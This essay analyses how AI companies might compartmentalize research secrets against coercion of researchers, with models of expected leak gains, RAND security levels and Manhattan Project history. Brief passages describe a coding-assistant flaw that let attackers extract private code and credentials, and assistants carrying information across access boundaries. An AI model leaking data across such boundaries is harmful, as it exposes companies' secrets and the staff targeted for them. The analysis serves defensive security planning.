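Suppose that a company has twelve secret insights, each with a compute multiplier of 1.3, and that their effects multiply fully. Together they multiply effective compute by 1.3¹², or about 23. By the formula for time saved, they would save 14 months for a rival whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Now suppose the company divides its researchers into four groups, each of which knows three of the insights. A researcher who tells everything they know gives away a multiplier of 1.3³, or 2.2, which would save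 the rival 3.5 months.

Suppose each approach by a coercer succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If one person knows everything, approaching that person gives the rival an expected gain of 0.3 × 14, or 4.2 months. If the coercer has to approach someone in each of the four groups, the expected gain is 4 × 0.3 × 3.5, which is also 4.2 months. Dividing the knowledge therefore doesn't reduce the expected loss if the coercer is willing and able to make all four approaches.

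He does run more risk, though. If each person he approaches has a 20 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

| | One person knows all twelve | Four groups, one approach | Four groups, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 4.2 months | 1.0 month | 4.2 months |
| Chance of gaining something | 30% | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of gaining all 14 months | 30% | 0% | 0.8% |
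| Chance that someone reports him | 20% | 20% | 59% |

If the first report ends the coercer's campaign, he makes about three approaches on average and the expected gain falls to 3.1 months. The company gets this benefit only if people who have been threatened feel able to report it. If nobody ever does, the four groups do little more than make his work harder. The division also raises his chance of learning something from 30 to 76 percent, and it may lead him to threaten four families instead of one.

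If the insights work only together, the coercer needs all four approaches to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. His expected gain drops from 4.2 months to about three days. A company would therefore be best protected by splitting a method between groups, so that each group knows a part that is useless alone. This would probably also obstruct the work most, because people building parts that depend on each other have the most to discuss.

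Real insights are more likely to overlap, as they did in experiments on the sources of algorithmic progress. If they do, a rival gains less from the fourth group's insights than from the first group's, so three insights are worth more than a quarter of the total. Compartmentalization therefore protects less than it does in the model.

The model also assumes that all the insights are equally valuable. If one is worth as much as the other eleven together, the coercer needs only somebody who knows that one. The company can't divide an idea that fits into a sentence, so it can only tell fewer people.

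The assumption that the approaches are independent is also doubtful. The first researcher to talk may give the attacker colleagues' names, or details of their lives that make the next threat more effective. But an early report of an approach could warn the others.

### People who know more than their share

Somebody has to combine the twelve insights into one training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that keeping staff within a single group is particularly difficult in AI research, because researchers often need to integrate insights from several areas. If five people at the company do this and the coercer can identify one of them, a single approach again gains him an expected 4.2 months. The compartments then help the company against him only by reducing the number of people it has to protect especially well from several hundred to five.

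Senior researchers may not be difficult to identify, because they give talks, appear on papers and have job titles that describe what they oversee. A research director may not remember exact settings, but she probably knows which of the company's major research efforts worked and which it abandoned. Of all the details of the company's methods, these are the easiest to explain quickly.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the same difficulty in the narrower case of filtering training data. They worry that an attacker who understands how a company filters its data could design harmful data that gets through. They therefore recommend dividing the stages of filtering among teams, for instance with one team looking for spam and another for hidden messages, so that no insider understands the whole process. They add that this would reduce productivity and concentrate power in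 the few researchers who do understand it. An attacker would also gain the most by coercing those researchers.

A company can reduce the number of integrators by using software to do some of the combining. At ISL3, RAND's benchmark includes systems that assemble the sensitive components only when a job runs and restrict access to the result afterwards. RAND proposes this to limit the number of complete copies, but it could also reduce the number of people who read the complete code. When a run fails, however, an engineer who has to find out whether the data or the training method is at fault will want to see both.

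Researchers also learn things unofficially. They overhear a conversation at lunch, see a whiteboard through an open door, or hear from a friend about another team's good results. ISL2 depends on managers and office culture to prevent this, and even the software at ISL3 can't log a conversation in a corridor. In the model with twelve insights, if a researcher has a 20 percent chance of picking up each of the nine that belong to other groups, she knows 4.8 insights on average instead of three, and what she could reveal is worth 5.6 months instead of 3.5. The company wouldn't know this, because its records would still list three.

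Transfers between groups have a larger effect. A researcher who has worked in three of the four groups may remember nine insights, worth more than ten months if all of them are still secret and useful. Researchers also accumulate knowledge when they change employers, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law don't stop expertise and methods from spreading.

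Under RAND's ISL5 benchmark, moves between the most sensitive groups are rare and require a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. A researcher will still remember her old group's recipe after six months away, but if she has no contact with the group during that time, some of what she knows will go out of date before she learns the next group's secrets. This works best for methods that go out of date quickly. Her memory of failed experiments could stay useful for longer, because a failed approach may remain a bad idea long after the company has replaced its successful ones.

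A company could estimate its exposure by counting how many insights each person knows and how many people know each insight. The authorization lists at ISL3 give a rough count, although they record what people may learn rather than what they have learned. A coercer could also use a complete list to choose whom to threaten. RAND recommends keeping the meaning of the codewords secret for a related reason.

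### AI assistants that answer across boundaries

A researcher might ask her company's coding assistant why her small test runs keep failing. If the assistant can search all of the company's code, it may suggest a fix that the training team wrote. She then knows part of the training recipe, although nobody decided to share it with her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this among the ways an insight can be stolen, and explain that such an assistant has broader permissions than anyone who uses it.

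How easily a company can stop an AI assistant from revealing one group's work to another depends on how the assistant got the information. If the assistant looks up files to answer questions, the company can restrict each search to files that the person asking is allowed to open. If developers have trained the assistant on everyone's code, the information is in the model's weights, where file permissions don't apply, and the assistant may reproduce it for anyone. To prevent that, the company would need a separate assistant for each group, trained only on that group's material.

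RAND's benchmark partly addresses this. From ISL2 upward, it calls for a review before developers train a model on sensitive insights, and it restricts the resulting model to the same security boundary as those insights. That restriction would keep ALPINE's methods from Dr Chen only if the company gave each group its own boundary. At ISL4, the benchmark bans coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers. An assistant that the company runs on its own computers would comply but could still pass information between groups.

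There is little evidence that AI assistants carry information across boundaries by accident. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers in 2025 found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, that let an attacker extract code and credentials from private projects. The case shows that an assistant can carry information across a boundary, but it involved a deliberate outside attack, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

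Companies would give up a lot by keeping AI assistants away from sensitive code. Banerjee and Aarne mention that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his code in December 2025. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) expect models that automate AI research to need extensive access to a company's code and training systems. The more useful an assistant is for research, the more it resembles an integrator whom anyone at the company can question.

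This matters most if a coercer keeps up the threat after the first meeting. A researcher who knows three insights can return to work and ask the assistant the coercer's questions. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies should report on whether they log conversations with the assistant and look for unusual patterns. If her company does this, a data researcher's sudden interest in the training method might stand out, but it might also look like ordinary curiosity.

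### What developers have said

The public knows little about how much AI companies compartmentalize their research knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have limited knowledge of how companies develop most advanced models, and that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets. Publishing details of a company's compartments would also help the people they are meant to keep out.

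OpenAI's compartmentalization policy, which the company called "information tenting", is the best documented because the Financial Times reported on it in July 2025. While OpenAI was developing the o1 reasoning model under the codename Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which summarised the newspaper's report. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, wrote that the policy restricted employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that it separated code, data and conversations between teams. The rule about conversations is unusual and important because access controls cannot govern what employees say to each other.

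OpenAI's tents make more sense as protection against leaks through staff than as part of its response to DeepSeek, which is how the press presented the policy. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but tents wouldn't prevent distillation. o1 also came out before DeepSeek's R1, so OpenAI must have been using tents already. The leak explanation is somewhat hard to reconcile with the rumour that OpenAI thought its competitors already knew the technique behind o1, though the company may have changed its mind at some point.

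Maginative reported that one person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." That suggests a different arrangement from the four groups in the model. A tent reduces the number of people who know about a project, but everyone inside may know all of it. If thirty people in a tent each know all twelve insights, a coercer who finds one of them can still gain 14 months. If OpenAI had divided the project itself, he would have gained less from each person, but more people could have told him something. Maginative also reported that the company has since refined its approach, so it may now divide projects more finely. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* said only that employees needed specific clearance for each project.

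In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards, and that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues take such insiders to include people who work with a state's intelligence service. A researcher acting under a foreign government's threats would be in much the same position, although unwillingly. The quotation comes from a discussion of insiders who might steal or misuse models, so it doesn't directly address how Anthropic divides knowledge among its researchers.

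The reported six-month embargo on some of Google DeepMind's papers delays outsiders' access to them, but it doesn't necessarily reduce what employees tell each other.

Some evidence suggests that industry practice is weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and says there are probably many similar cases that aren't publicly known. It adds that a company can protect its public product well while leaving internal code and experiment records comparatively exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that developers and governments had probably neglected security for algorithmic secrets more than for weights. Neither work measured how many researchers at any company know its most valuable methods.

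Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access to internal models, and whether staff who think somebody is targeting them have a confidential way to report it. Their proposal concerns access to models, but a company could give the same kind of figures for insights, such as how many people know a complete training recipe. Regulators could then check whether that number was falling.

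### Whether a researcher can prove that she doesn't know

Because of compartmentalization, Dr Chen doesn't know ALPINE's recipe, so a coercer can't get it from her even if he thinks she knows it. But her safety, and her parents', may depend on what he believes. If he has decided that she is hiding the recipe, he will take her honest denials for lies.

Researchers can prove they know a method by describing it for the coercer's engineers to test, but they have no equivalent way to prove they don't know it. Users of the disk-encryption program VeraCrypt face a similar problem. The program lets them hide a second encrypted volume inside the first, with its own password, so a user who has only one volume can't prove to an interrogator that there is no second password to reveal.

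Some rough numbers show how little a denial achieves. Suppose the coercer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Dr Chen knows the recipe. Somebody who doesn't know it will always deny knowing it, and he expects that somebody who does know it would also deny it 70 percent of the time at first. After her denial, the probability that she knows is

0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.51

Her denial has barely changed his mind. If he makes a threat so severe that only 20 percent of people who knew the recipe would still deny it, her denial would lower his estimate of the chance that she knows it from the original 60 percent to 23 percent. So he has a reason to make the threat worse even if she is telling the truth, because her denial convinces him only if he thinks almost anyone who knew the recipe would have given it up.

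The coercer's starting belief about what a data researcher knows makes a much larger difference. If he already knew that the company kept its data researchers away from training methods, he might start by giving a 10 percent chance that she knew them, and her first denial would lower that to 7 percent. He would then be more likely to leave her alone, or to settle for what she knows about data. A company can therefore help its staff by publicizing that it divides its research, without revealing who belongs to which group. The newspaper reports about OpenAI's tents may have had this effect.

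A company's reputation for dividing knowledge protects only people who could plausibly not know what a coercer wants. A coercer who has heard that everyone in a compartment knows everything in it won't believe a member who claims to know only a part. A research director can hardly claim ignorance, and the coercer may turn to her because he has learned that junior staff know little. The company would then have moved the danger from many people to a few, whom it would need to protect in other ways.

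A researcher who doesn't know the recipe has few good options if a coercer doesn't believe her. She could log in to the company's systems in front of him to prove that she can't open it now, but that wouldn't prove that nobody ever explained it to her. If she invented an answer and his engineers tested it, he would have evidence that she lies.

A researcher who doesn't know what the person coercing her wants to learn could still name someone who does. At ISL5 she can't, because the company has hidden ALPINE's membership from her. This protects her colleagues and their families, but it also deprives her of the one piece of information that might have persuaded him to let her go. A company that adopts this rule is asking her to bear some extra risk for her colleagues' sake, and it should tell her so before she joins the group.

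## What compartmentalization costs in research speed

Compartmentalization stops Dr Chen from revealing ALPINE's recipe, but it also stops her from using it. She has to choose data for a training method that she knows only from a summary, so she may choose badly or take longer to choose well. If many of her colleagues are in the same position, the company's research slows down and its competitors gain on it.

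### How boundaries slow research down

The most obvious way compartmentalization slows research is by making researchers wait for answers. With no compartments, Dr Chen gets her answer in one message. At ISL2 her question goes through two managers, and at ISL4 two members of ALPINE have to approve it. Suppose her project takes 40 working days and needs five answers from ALPINE, each of which depends on the one before. If every answer takes two days, the project takes 50 days. She can do other work while she waits, so she loses less than ten days of output, but anyone who needs her result gets it two weeks late.

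A researcher may also ask fewer questions. She will happily raise a half-formed idea with a colleague over lunch, but she is less likely to take it to her manager. The company can't easily measure this loss, since its logs record only the questions people asked.

Compartmentalization may also make researchers' answers worse. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), the physicist Leo Szilard described what his colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, called the "question-answer game". Their Chicago laboratory designed reactors for making plutonium, and the chemical company du Pont was building them. If du Pont asked only how far apart to put the reactors, the scientists would assume the worst and recommend ten miles. Szilard wrote that if they had been dealing with the whole problem, they would have looked for a compromise between safety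 and the time, labour and materials that the distance required.

An ALPINE researcher who doesn't know why Dr Chen is asking could be too cautious in the same way. He might tell her to avoid a type of text when a small change to his recipe would make it usable.

Separated teams can also repeat each other's work, particularly failed experiments, because a team has little reason to write up work it abandoned. Each team may also assume that the other is handling a problem. Szilard's laboratory stopped work on several technical questions in early 1943 because it understood that du Pont was dealing with them. One was how to seal 50,000 pieces of uranium in aluminium cans so that the cooling water would not corrode them. At the end of the year, the laboratory found that du Pont had not solved these questions, so it had to resume work on them. In February 1944, four months before the reactors were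 due to start, nobody had settled the details of the cans.

Some duplication is useful. If two teams get the same result independently, a bug in one team's code probably didn't cause it.

Errors last longer when fewer people can see the work. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes going from group to group in Chicago to learn about the bomb before the Los Alamos laboratory opened. One group had spent three months on a problem. Feynman suggested another method, and the man explaining the problem to him solved it in half an hour. Other groups also explained their problems to him, but he left without helping them. His story shows that an outsider can save a group months of work, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

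An AI developer may need such visitors more than most companies do. A bug in a training program often lets the program keep running but makes the model learn a little less than it should, and the team may blame the method. If the company lets a researcher from another group see the work, she could recognise the symptom from her own.

### Ideas that work only together

Delays and repeated experiments would slow almost any kind of research. AI research has a further problem, because a choice of data, architecture or training method that looks bad on its own can work well in combination with others. In the invented example below, each number is the amount of computing needed to reach the same performance, with the company's current method set at 100.

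| | Old training schedule | New training schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 100 | 103 |
| New data | 104 | 75 |

The data team tries the new data with the old schedule, sees the cost rise by 4 percent, and drops the new data. The training team tries the new schedule with the old data and drops the new schedule. Both teams have tested their own ideas properly, but the company misses a saving of a quarter because neither team tried the new data and the new schedule together.

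Ideas can also overlap, as the improvements to small transformers did. Teams that can't see each other's work may each report a large improvement from fixing the same weakness, and a manager who multiplies their figures will plan for a model the company can't build.

A company could ask a few integrators to test combinations, but ten possible changes give 1,024 combinations, so the integrators would have to guess which ones are promising. To do that, they would need to know how each change works, and this knowledge would make them the people a coercer most wants to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies structure their work so that few people need access to several top-level compartments. This is easier when the company already knows which ideas belong together.

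### Hiring and morale

The strictest security levels also affect who will work for the company. At ISL4, RAND's benchmark includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of staff publications and social media, a duty to report relationships, and searches when people leave secure workspaces. ISL5 adds security clearances from a single country and a ban on remote work on sensitive insights, and staff might have to live on site.

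These rules would exclude many researchers and put off others. The engineer whose parents live abroad might not get a clearance. A coercer then couldn't use her as a source, but the company would lose everything she could have contributed. Researchers who want to publish, or to have some say in where they live, could go to a competitor with looser rules.

The effect on morale is harder to predict, because some people enjoy belonging to a secret project and others resent being shut out of one. A researcher who doesn't know what her work is for may also stop looking for ways to improve it, as some staff at Los Alamos did.

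### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wanted each person to know everything needed for their job and nothing else. He later claimed that this also made people more efficient, because they kept to their own work. He had orders to produce the bomb as early as possible, and he told everyone on the project to telephone him directly if they thought anything would delay it by even a day. But a chemist who knew only his own part of the project could notice a missing delivery much more easily than he could notice that another group had already solved his problem.

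At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to accept an exception, a weekly colloquium where the laboratory's scientists discussed one another's work. In exchange, they were isolated from the outside world, with fences around the laboratory and censors reading their letters. Somewhat like one of OpenAI's tents, the laboratory was hard to enter but fairly open inside. This openness let people combine ideas from different groups, but it also gave Klaus Fuchs more information to pass to the Soviet Union. We can't directly measure how much time the colloquium saved, because nobody built a second Los Alamos with closed groups.

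In notes for a conversation with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the army took over, Szilard argued that secrecy had already seriously harmed the project. His best example comes from Columbia University, where he and Enrico Fermi were measuring how uranium fissions and Harold Urey was trying to separate its isotopes. From the autumn of 1940, the authorities prohibited related groups from exchanging views freely. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi therefore failed to realise that separated uranium could make a small bomb, although they had made the relevant measurements themselves. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with one another, did realise it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

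If the Columbia groups would otherwise have seen the possibility as soon as the ban began, the ban delayed them by eight or nine months. That estimate is probably too high, because they might have taken some time to see it even with free discussion. Fermi's interests could also explain the delay. Mark Oliphant, a physicist who visited him in 1941, found that Fermi wanted to know whether a reactor would work and had no interest in bombs. The ban also came two years before Groves took charge, so his rules didn't cause the delay.

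Szilard also thought it more likely than not that better ways to separate uranium would have existed by 1944 if more scientists had known the basic facts. He admitted that nobody could say which inventions secrecy had prevented. He suggested that people might find out if German physicists turned out to have a far better method. They didn't, but their failure had so many other causes that it is only weak evidence against his view.

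His notes do mention definite losses of four and five months, but he blamed the first on the choice of an unsuitable engineering firm and the second on a decision to move an experimental reactor to Tennessee. He complained more broadly that officials made such decisions without the people who understood the work. Adding these months to the Columbia delay would mix delays caused by secrecy with delays caused by bad management.

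Szilard was writing while the events were fresh, which makes him a better witness than someone recalling them decades later. But he wanted to persuade Bush to change the system, and he was on bad terms with Groves, who had security officers watching him. He was also too pessimistic about the project. He gave both du Pont's reactors and the gas-diffusion plant for separating uranium little more than an even chance of success, and both worked. Still, he supported keeping the work secret from Germany, and had been one of the first to urge physicists not to publish their uranium results. He objected to keeping it from his colleagues.

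### Feynman's computing staff

Feynman described a computing group at Los Alamos that used IBM punched-card machines to simulate implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core. As *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) explains, the operators punched the starting conditions onto cards and fed them through a sequence of machines to follow the implosion in small steps of time. The army had chosen clever young men with engineering ability for the job but told them nothing about it. By his account, they processed numbers that meant nothing to them and finished three problems in nine months.

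When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to tell the men what their work was for. According to Feynman, the men then worked at night without supervision, invented better procedures, and finished nine problems in three months, which he called nearly ten times as fast as before.

The group clearly became much faster, but how much faster is uncertain. Nine problems in three months is nine times the old rate. Feynman also recalls a colleague telling him, near the end of the war, that the group was producing nearly two problems a month, which is about six times the old rate. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of his work there, the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a little over a fourfold improvement.

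Several other things had changed as well:

- **Supervision.** Feynman's predecessor had stopped managing the group because he was absorbed in making one machine print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had.
- **Parallel work.** The group began to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colours.
- **Equipment.** According to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (2021), the original machines arrived in April 1944, and machines that could also divide followed in November. If the nine slow months began in April, the group had the new machines for only the last part of them.
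- **Practice.** The men had done the job for nine months by then.

If running three problems at once tripled the output, the lecture, better supervision, better machines and practice would together account for the remaining factor of three in a ninefold gain. But the men may have found some of the improvements because they understood the work, so the causes may not be entirely separate.

One of their inventions supports Feynman's explanation. When they found an error, they used to run the whole deck again. Then they noticed that a wrong number affected only the nearby cards at first and spread a little further with every cycle. So they recalculated about ten cards around the error while the full deck of fifty kept moving, and then put the corrected cards back. Someone would have a reason to expect errors to spread like this if they knew that the cards described a physical process, but not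 if they saw only columns of digits.

The story is good evidence that people can work badly when they don't know what they are doing or why. It is much weaker evidence about Dr Chen, who knows that she is choosing data to train a model and has a summary of what the method needs. Her company can't expect a ninefold gain from showing her the full recipe. Given the story, though, explaining the purpose of a task seems an easy precaution, even when the method stays secret.

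Secrecy didn't always slow the computing group much. IBM wasn't allowed to know where its machines were going, so it could not send anyone to assemble them. The army found an IBM technician it had already drafted, but he arrived three days after the machines. By then, Feynman and two colleagues had put most of them together from the blueprints.

A more dangerous case came from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, and Feynman found large lots stored on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules safely unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed to let him explain. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plants. An AI company's safety team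 might face a similar problem if it had to test a model without knowing how its colleagues had trained it.

### A measured effect among sales staff

Recollections can show how secrecy causes delay, but an experiment can measure the effect of sharing knowledge more directly. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues ran one in a sales company (*Workplace Knowledge Flows*). They encouraged some workers to ask a randomly chosen partner for advice in structured meetings. They gave others a financial incentive based on the partners' joint sales, to give the person with the knowledge a reason to share it.

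According to the published abstract (2020), the workers in the advice meetings sold over 15 percent more on average, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The incentives raised sales only temporarily. Telling coworkers to share knowledge also narrowed the gap between the best and worst performers.

The results suggest that the main obstacle to learning from colleagues was the difficulty of asking. Colleagues apparently had useful knowledge, and once the company arranged a meeting, the workers learned it and continued to benefit. A need-to-know rule also makes asking harder, because Dr Chen has to justify each question to her manager before anyone in ALPINE hears it.

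If sharing raised a company's output by 15 percent and the company then lost that whole gain, its output would fall from 115 to 100, or by 13 percent. An AI company can't assume it would slow down by the same amount. Sales staff do similar jobs, so a tip that works for one often works for another, and the company sees the result in its sales figures within days, whereas AI researchers in different groups do different jobs. The loss would be smaller if most of what ALPINE knows is useless to Dr Chen, which it might be, but it could be much larger if her data and ALPINE's method work only as a pair, as in the invented example.

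An AI company could measure how compartmentalization affects the speed of its own research. It could introduce compartments in some groups a few months before others, choosing the order at random, and compare how long similar projects take and how often groups repeat a failed experiment. The groups would need to be similar enough to compare, and a few months might be too short to show what was lost because good ideas from different groups were never combined. Even a rough result would be more relevant than figures from a sales company or a wartime laboratory.

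### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden on research only qualitatively. They say ISL1 and ISL2 impose a minimal burden, staff will notice the constraints at ISL3, and ISL4 and ISL5 are likely to fundamentally change how a company operates. At the top levels, they expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for model weights, because protecting insights means restricting what people say and do every day.

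The experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally did not dispute that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company. Several experts from conventional cybersecurity also questioned whether some physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or good value, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential against a state.

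Both groups could be right about different companies. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo said that a Manhattan Project for AI would need RAND's top security level only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. A company that mainly fears criminals would have little reason to accept the burdens of ISL5.

ISL2 is easier to justify, because at that level Dr Chen gets a summary instead of the recipe. If RAND is right about the burden, the company can get much of the benefit with little disruption. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call need-to-know sharing a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organisations. That change could affect research more than the word "minimal" suggests.

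### When the protection is worth the delay

The experts' disagreement can be expressed as a calculation. Suppose restrictions slow a company's progress by a fraction s for T months, which shortens its lead by sT months. If a leak would shorten the lead by L months, the restrictions preserve more of the lead than they lose, on average, when they reduce the probability of a leak by more than sT/L.

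Restrictions that slow research by 10 percent for a year delay it by 1.2 months. An insight with a compute multiplier of 3 saves a rival 4.9 months if the rival is adding chips quickly, so to be worth the delay, the restrictions must cut the chance of a leak by more than 24 percentage points, for instance from 40 percent to below 16. If the rival can't get more chips, the same insight saves it 12 months, and a cut of 10 points is enough.

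| Slowdown for a year | Lead lost | Cut needed if L = 4.9 months | Cut needed if L = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 months | 5 points | 2 points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 12 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 24 points | 10 points |
| 13% | 1.6 months | 32 points | 13 points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 49 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 6 months | Never worth it | 50 points |

The figures for L = 4.9 assume that the restrictions delay everything, including the company's use of new chips. They are too strict if only the search for better methods slows down. If research goes 10 percent slower but the chips arrive on time, the company's effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3^0.9, or 13.4, in a year instead of 15. The company could make up that difference in about half a month, so it needs a cut of only 10 points. With this correction, the figures for L = 4.9 match those for L = 12.

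Estimating how much the restrictions reduce the risk is harder, but the earlier model of twelve insights in four groups gives some idea. Without the division, the coercer's expected gain was 4.2 months. The next table shows how much dividing the knowledge reduces that gain, and the largest slowdown the company should accept for that reduction. It assumes a 10 percent chance each year that somebody tries to coerce the company's staff. This figure is only illustrative, because there is no good evidence of the true frequency.

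| What happens if someone tries | Expected loss avoided | Largest slowdown worth accepting, if everything slows | If only research on methods slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| He approaches one person | 3.2 months | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| He approaches up to four, and the first report stops him | 1.1 months | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| He approaches all four, and nobody reports him | None | 0% | 0% |
| He approaches all four, but the insights work only together | 4.1 months | 3.4% | 8.4% |

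On these assumptions, coercion alone would not justify a 10 percent slowdown in any of the four cases. If an attempt were certain every year, the acceptable slowdowns would be ten times as large, so a company with good reason to expect an attempt could accept a larger slowdown. A company that makes it safe for researchers to report attempts gets more protection from the same compartments without slowing research further.

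Compartments also reduce losses from bribery, hacking, careless talk and staff who leave for competitors. A company should weigh all of these benefits against the slowdown in research. Some of these leaks are probably much more common than threats against researchers, so reducing them may be enough to justify the slowdown, and protection against coercion would then require no further loss of speed.

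When compartmentalization slows a company's research, the company loses ground to every competitor, whereas a leak helps the rival that obtains the insight. While a company guards its methods from a foreign state for a year, another American company may overtake it. The company loses less of its lead if its competitors adopt similar restrictions, because they slow down too.

Whether restrictions are worthwhile also depends on how long they last. If a competitor is going to publish a method in six weeks, a leak today would shorten the company's lead by at most 1.4 months. To justify a 10 percent slowdown for a year, the restrictions would have to cut the chance of a leak by 87 percentage points. If the company lifts them when the method is published, they need to cut it by only 10 points. A company could therefore save a good deal of time by regularly reviewing its compartments and opening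 those whose secrets are out of date.

All of this assumes the lead is worth keeping. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the wider effects of spreading general improvements in AI as highly contested. A method that makes models cheaper to run might benefit the public more if every developer had it, even though its inventor would lose money. A government might slow its own developers considerably to keep a method for designing weapons from a hostile state, and the months of commercial lead would have little influence on that decision.

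## Other ways to make remembered knowledge less useful to a coercer

A company that can't add more compartments can still give its researchers less to remember, plant differences in what they learn, wait for their knowledge to go out of date, publish it, or keep them away from people who might threaten them. The company should check whether each measure still limits the loss if a researcher tells everything she knows. It should also check whether the measure leaves her and her family safer, because some measures protect the secret by putting her in more danger.

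### Tools and AI agents that hold the recipe

Suppose Dr Chen, the data researcher in RAND's example, wants to know which of two datasets suits ALPINE's training recipe. The company could build a tool that trains a small model on each dataset with ALPINE's settings and gives her a score for each. She could choose well without learning the settings or waiting for someone in ALPINE to write a summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe systems that assemble a recipe only while a job runs, and these could work this way.

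A coercer who questioned her would learn which data scored well and how to use the tool. To learn more, he would have to send her back to the tool, where the company could log what she submitted. The tool also gives her a believable reason for not knowing the recipe.

She could still work out some of the recipe. She could roughly estimate the model's size from how long a run takes and how much memory it uses, and a plot of the model's error might show when the learning rate drops. The company could hide everything except the scores, but then she would have little information for diagnosing a failed run. Whoever writes and repairs the tool would also still know the recipe.

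AI agents can take over some of that work too. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic reported all of these figures about itself, and its own models made the ratings behind the research figures.

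An engineer who reviews Claude's code probably remembers less of it than one who wrote it by hand, but this makes little difference to a coercer because nobody could recite a large codebase either way. A coercer would rather learn which ideas worked, and a person supervising AI agents has to know that to decide what the agents should try next. The agents' reports may even help the coercer, because a page summarising fifty experiments is much easier to remember than the experiments themselves.

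A supervisor may also see more of the company's work than a researcher used to. In the earlier example, a company divided twelve insights among four groups, and each researcher could save a fast-growing rival 3.5 months. If agents did most of the work and three supervisors each followed nine of the twelve insights, the company would have fewer people to protect, but each would be a much better target because they could save the rival 10.5 months.

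If each supervisor directed AI agents in only one area and software combined the results, the knowledge would move from people's heads to files and logs. Access controls could protect it there, provided the company stopped its AI assistants from giving one group's information to another. But fewer people would understand enough to notice when an agent had made a mistake.

Anthropic's figures don't show which of these is happening, because they measure who does the work, not what the supervisors understand. A company could find out by asking a few supervisors to write down a recent recipe without notes and having someone who worked on it check what they wrote.

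### A password that nobody can recite

Ideally, a researcher could use a secret without being able to tell it to anyone. Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) did something like this with a password in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*. They wanted to defeat rubber-hose cryptanalysis, the use of force or threats to make someone give up a key.

Volunteers trained with a computer game in which circles fell down six columns and the player pressed the matching key as each one reached the bottom. Most of the circles followed a repeating sequence of 30 keystrokes, which was the password, but nobody told the players this. Each ordered pair of different keys occurs exactly once in the sequence, so no pair stands out. There are 6⁴ × 24⁶, or nearly 248 billion, such sequences, so a random one contains about 38 bits of information. Training took 30 to 45 minutes and included 3,780 circles. The game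 adjusted its speed to keep each player at about 70 percent correct.

To log in, the person plays again for five or six minutes. This time the game mixes the trained sequence with two unfamiliar ones, and it accepts the player if

p₀ > (p₁ + p₂)/2 + σ

Here p₀ is the fraction of correct keystrokes on the trained sequence, p₁ and p₂ are the fractions on the other two, and σ is a margin that makes a lucky pass unlikely.

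In the first experiment, 35 people got 79.2 percent of keystrokes right on the trained sequence and 70.6 percent on the others. The later journal version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* adds that the difference was statistically detectable in only 25 of the 35. A lock that required a detectable difference would have kept out the other ten. Other volunteers who returned after one or two weeks had forgotten some of the sequence but still did better on it than on untrained ones.

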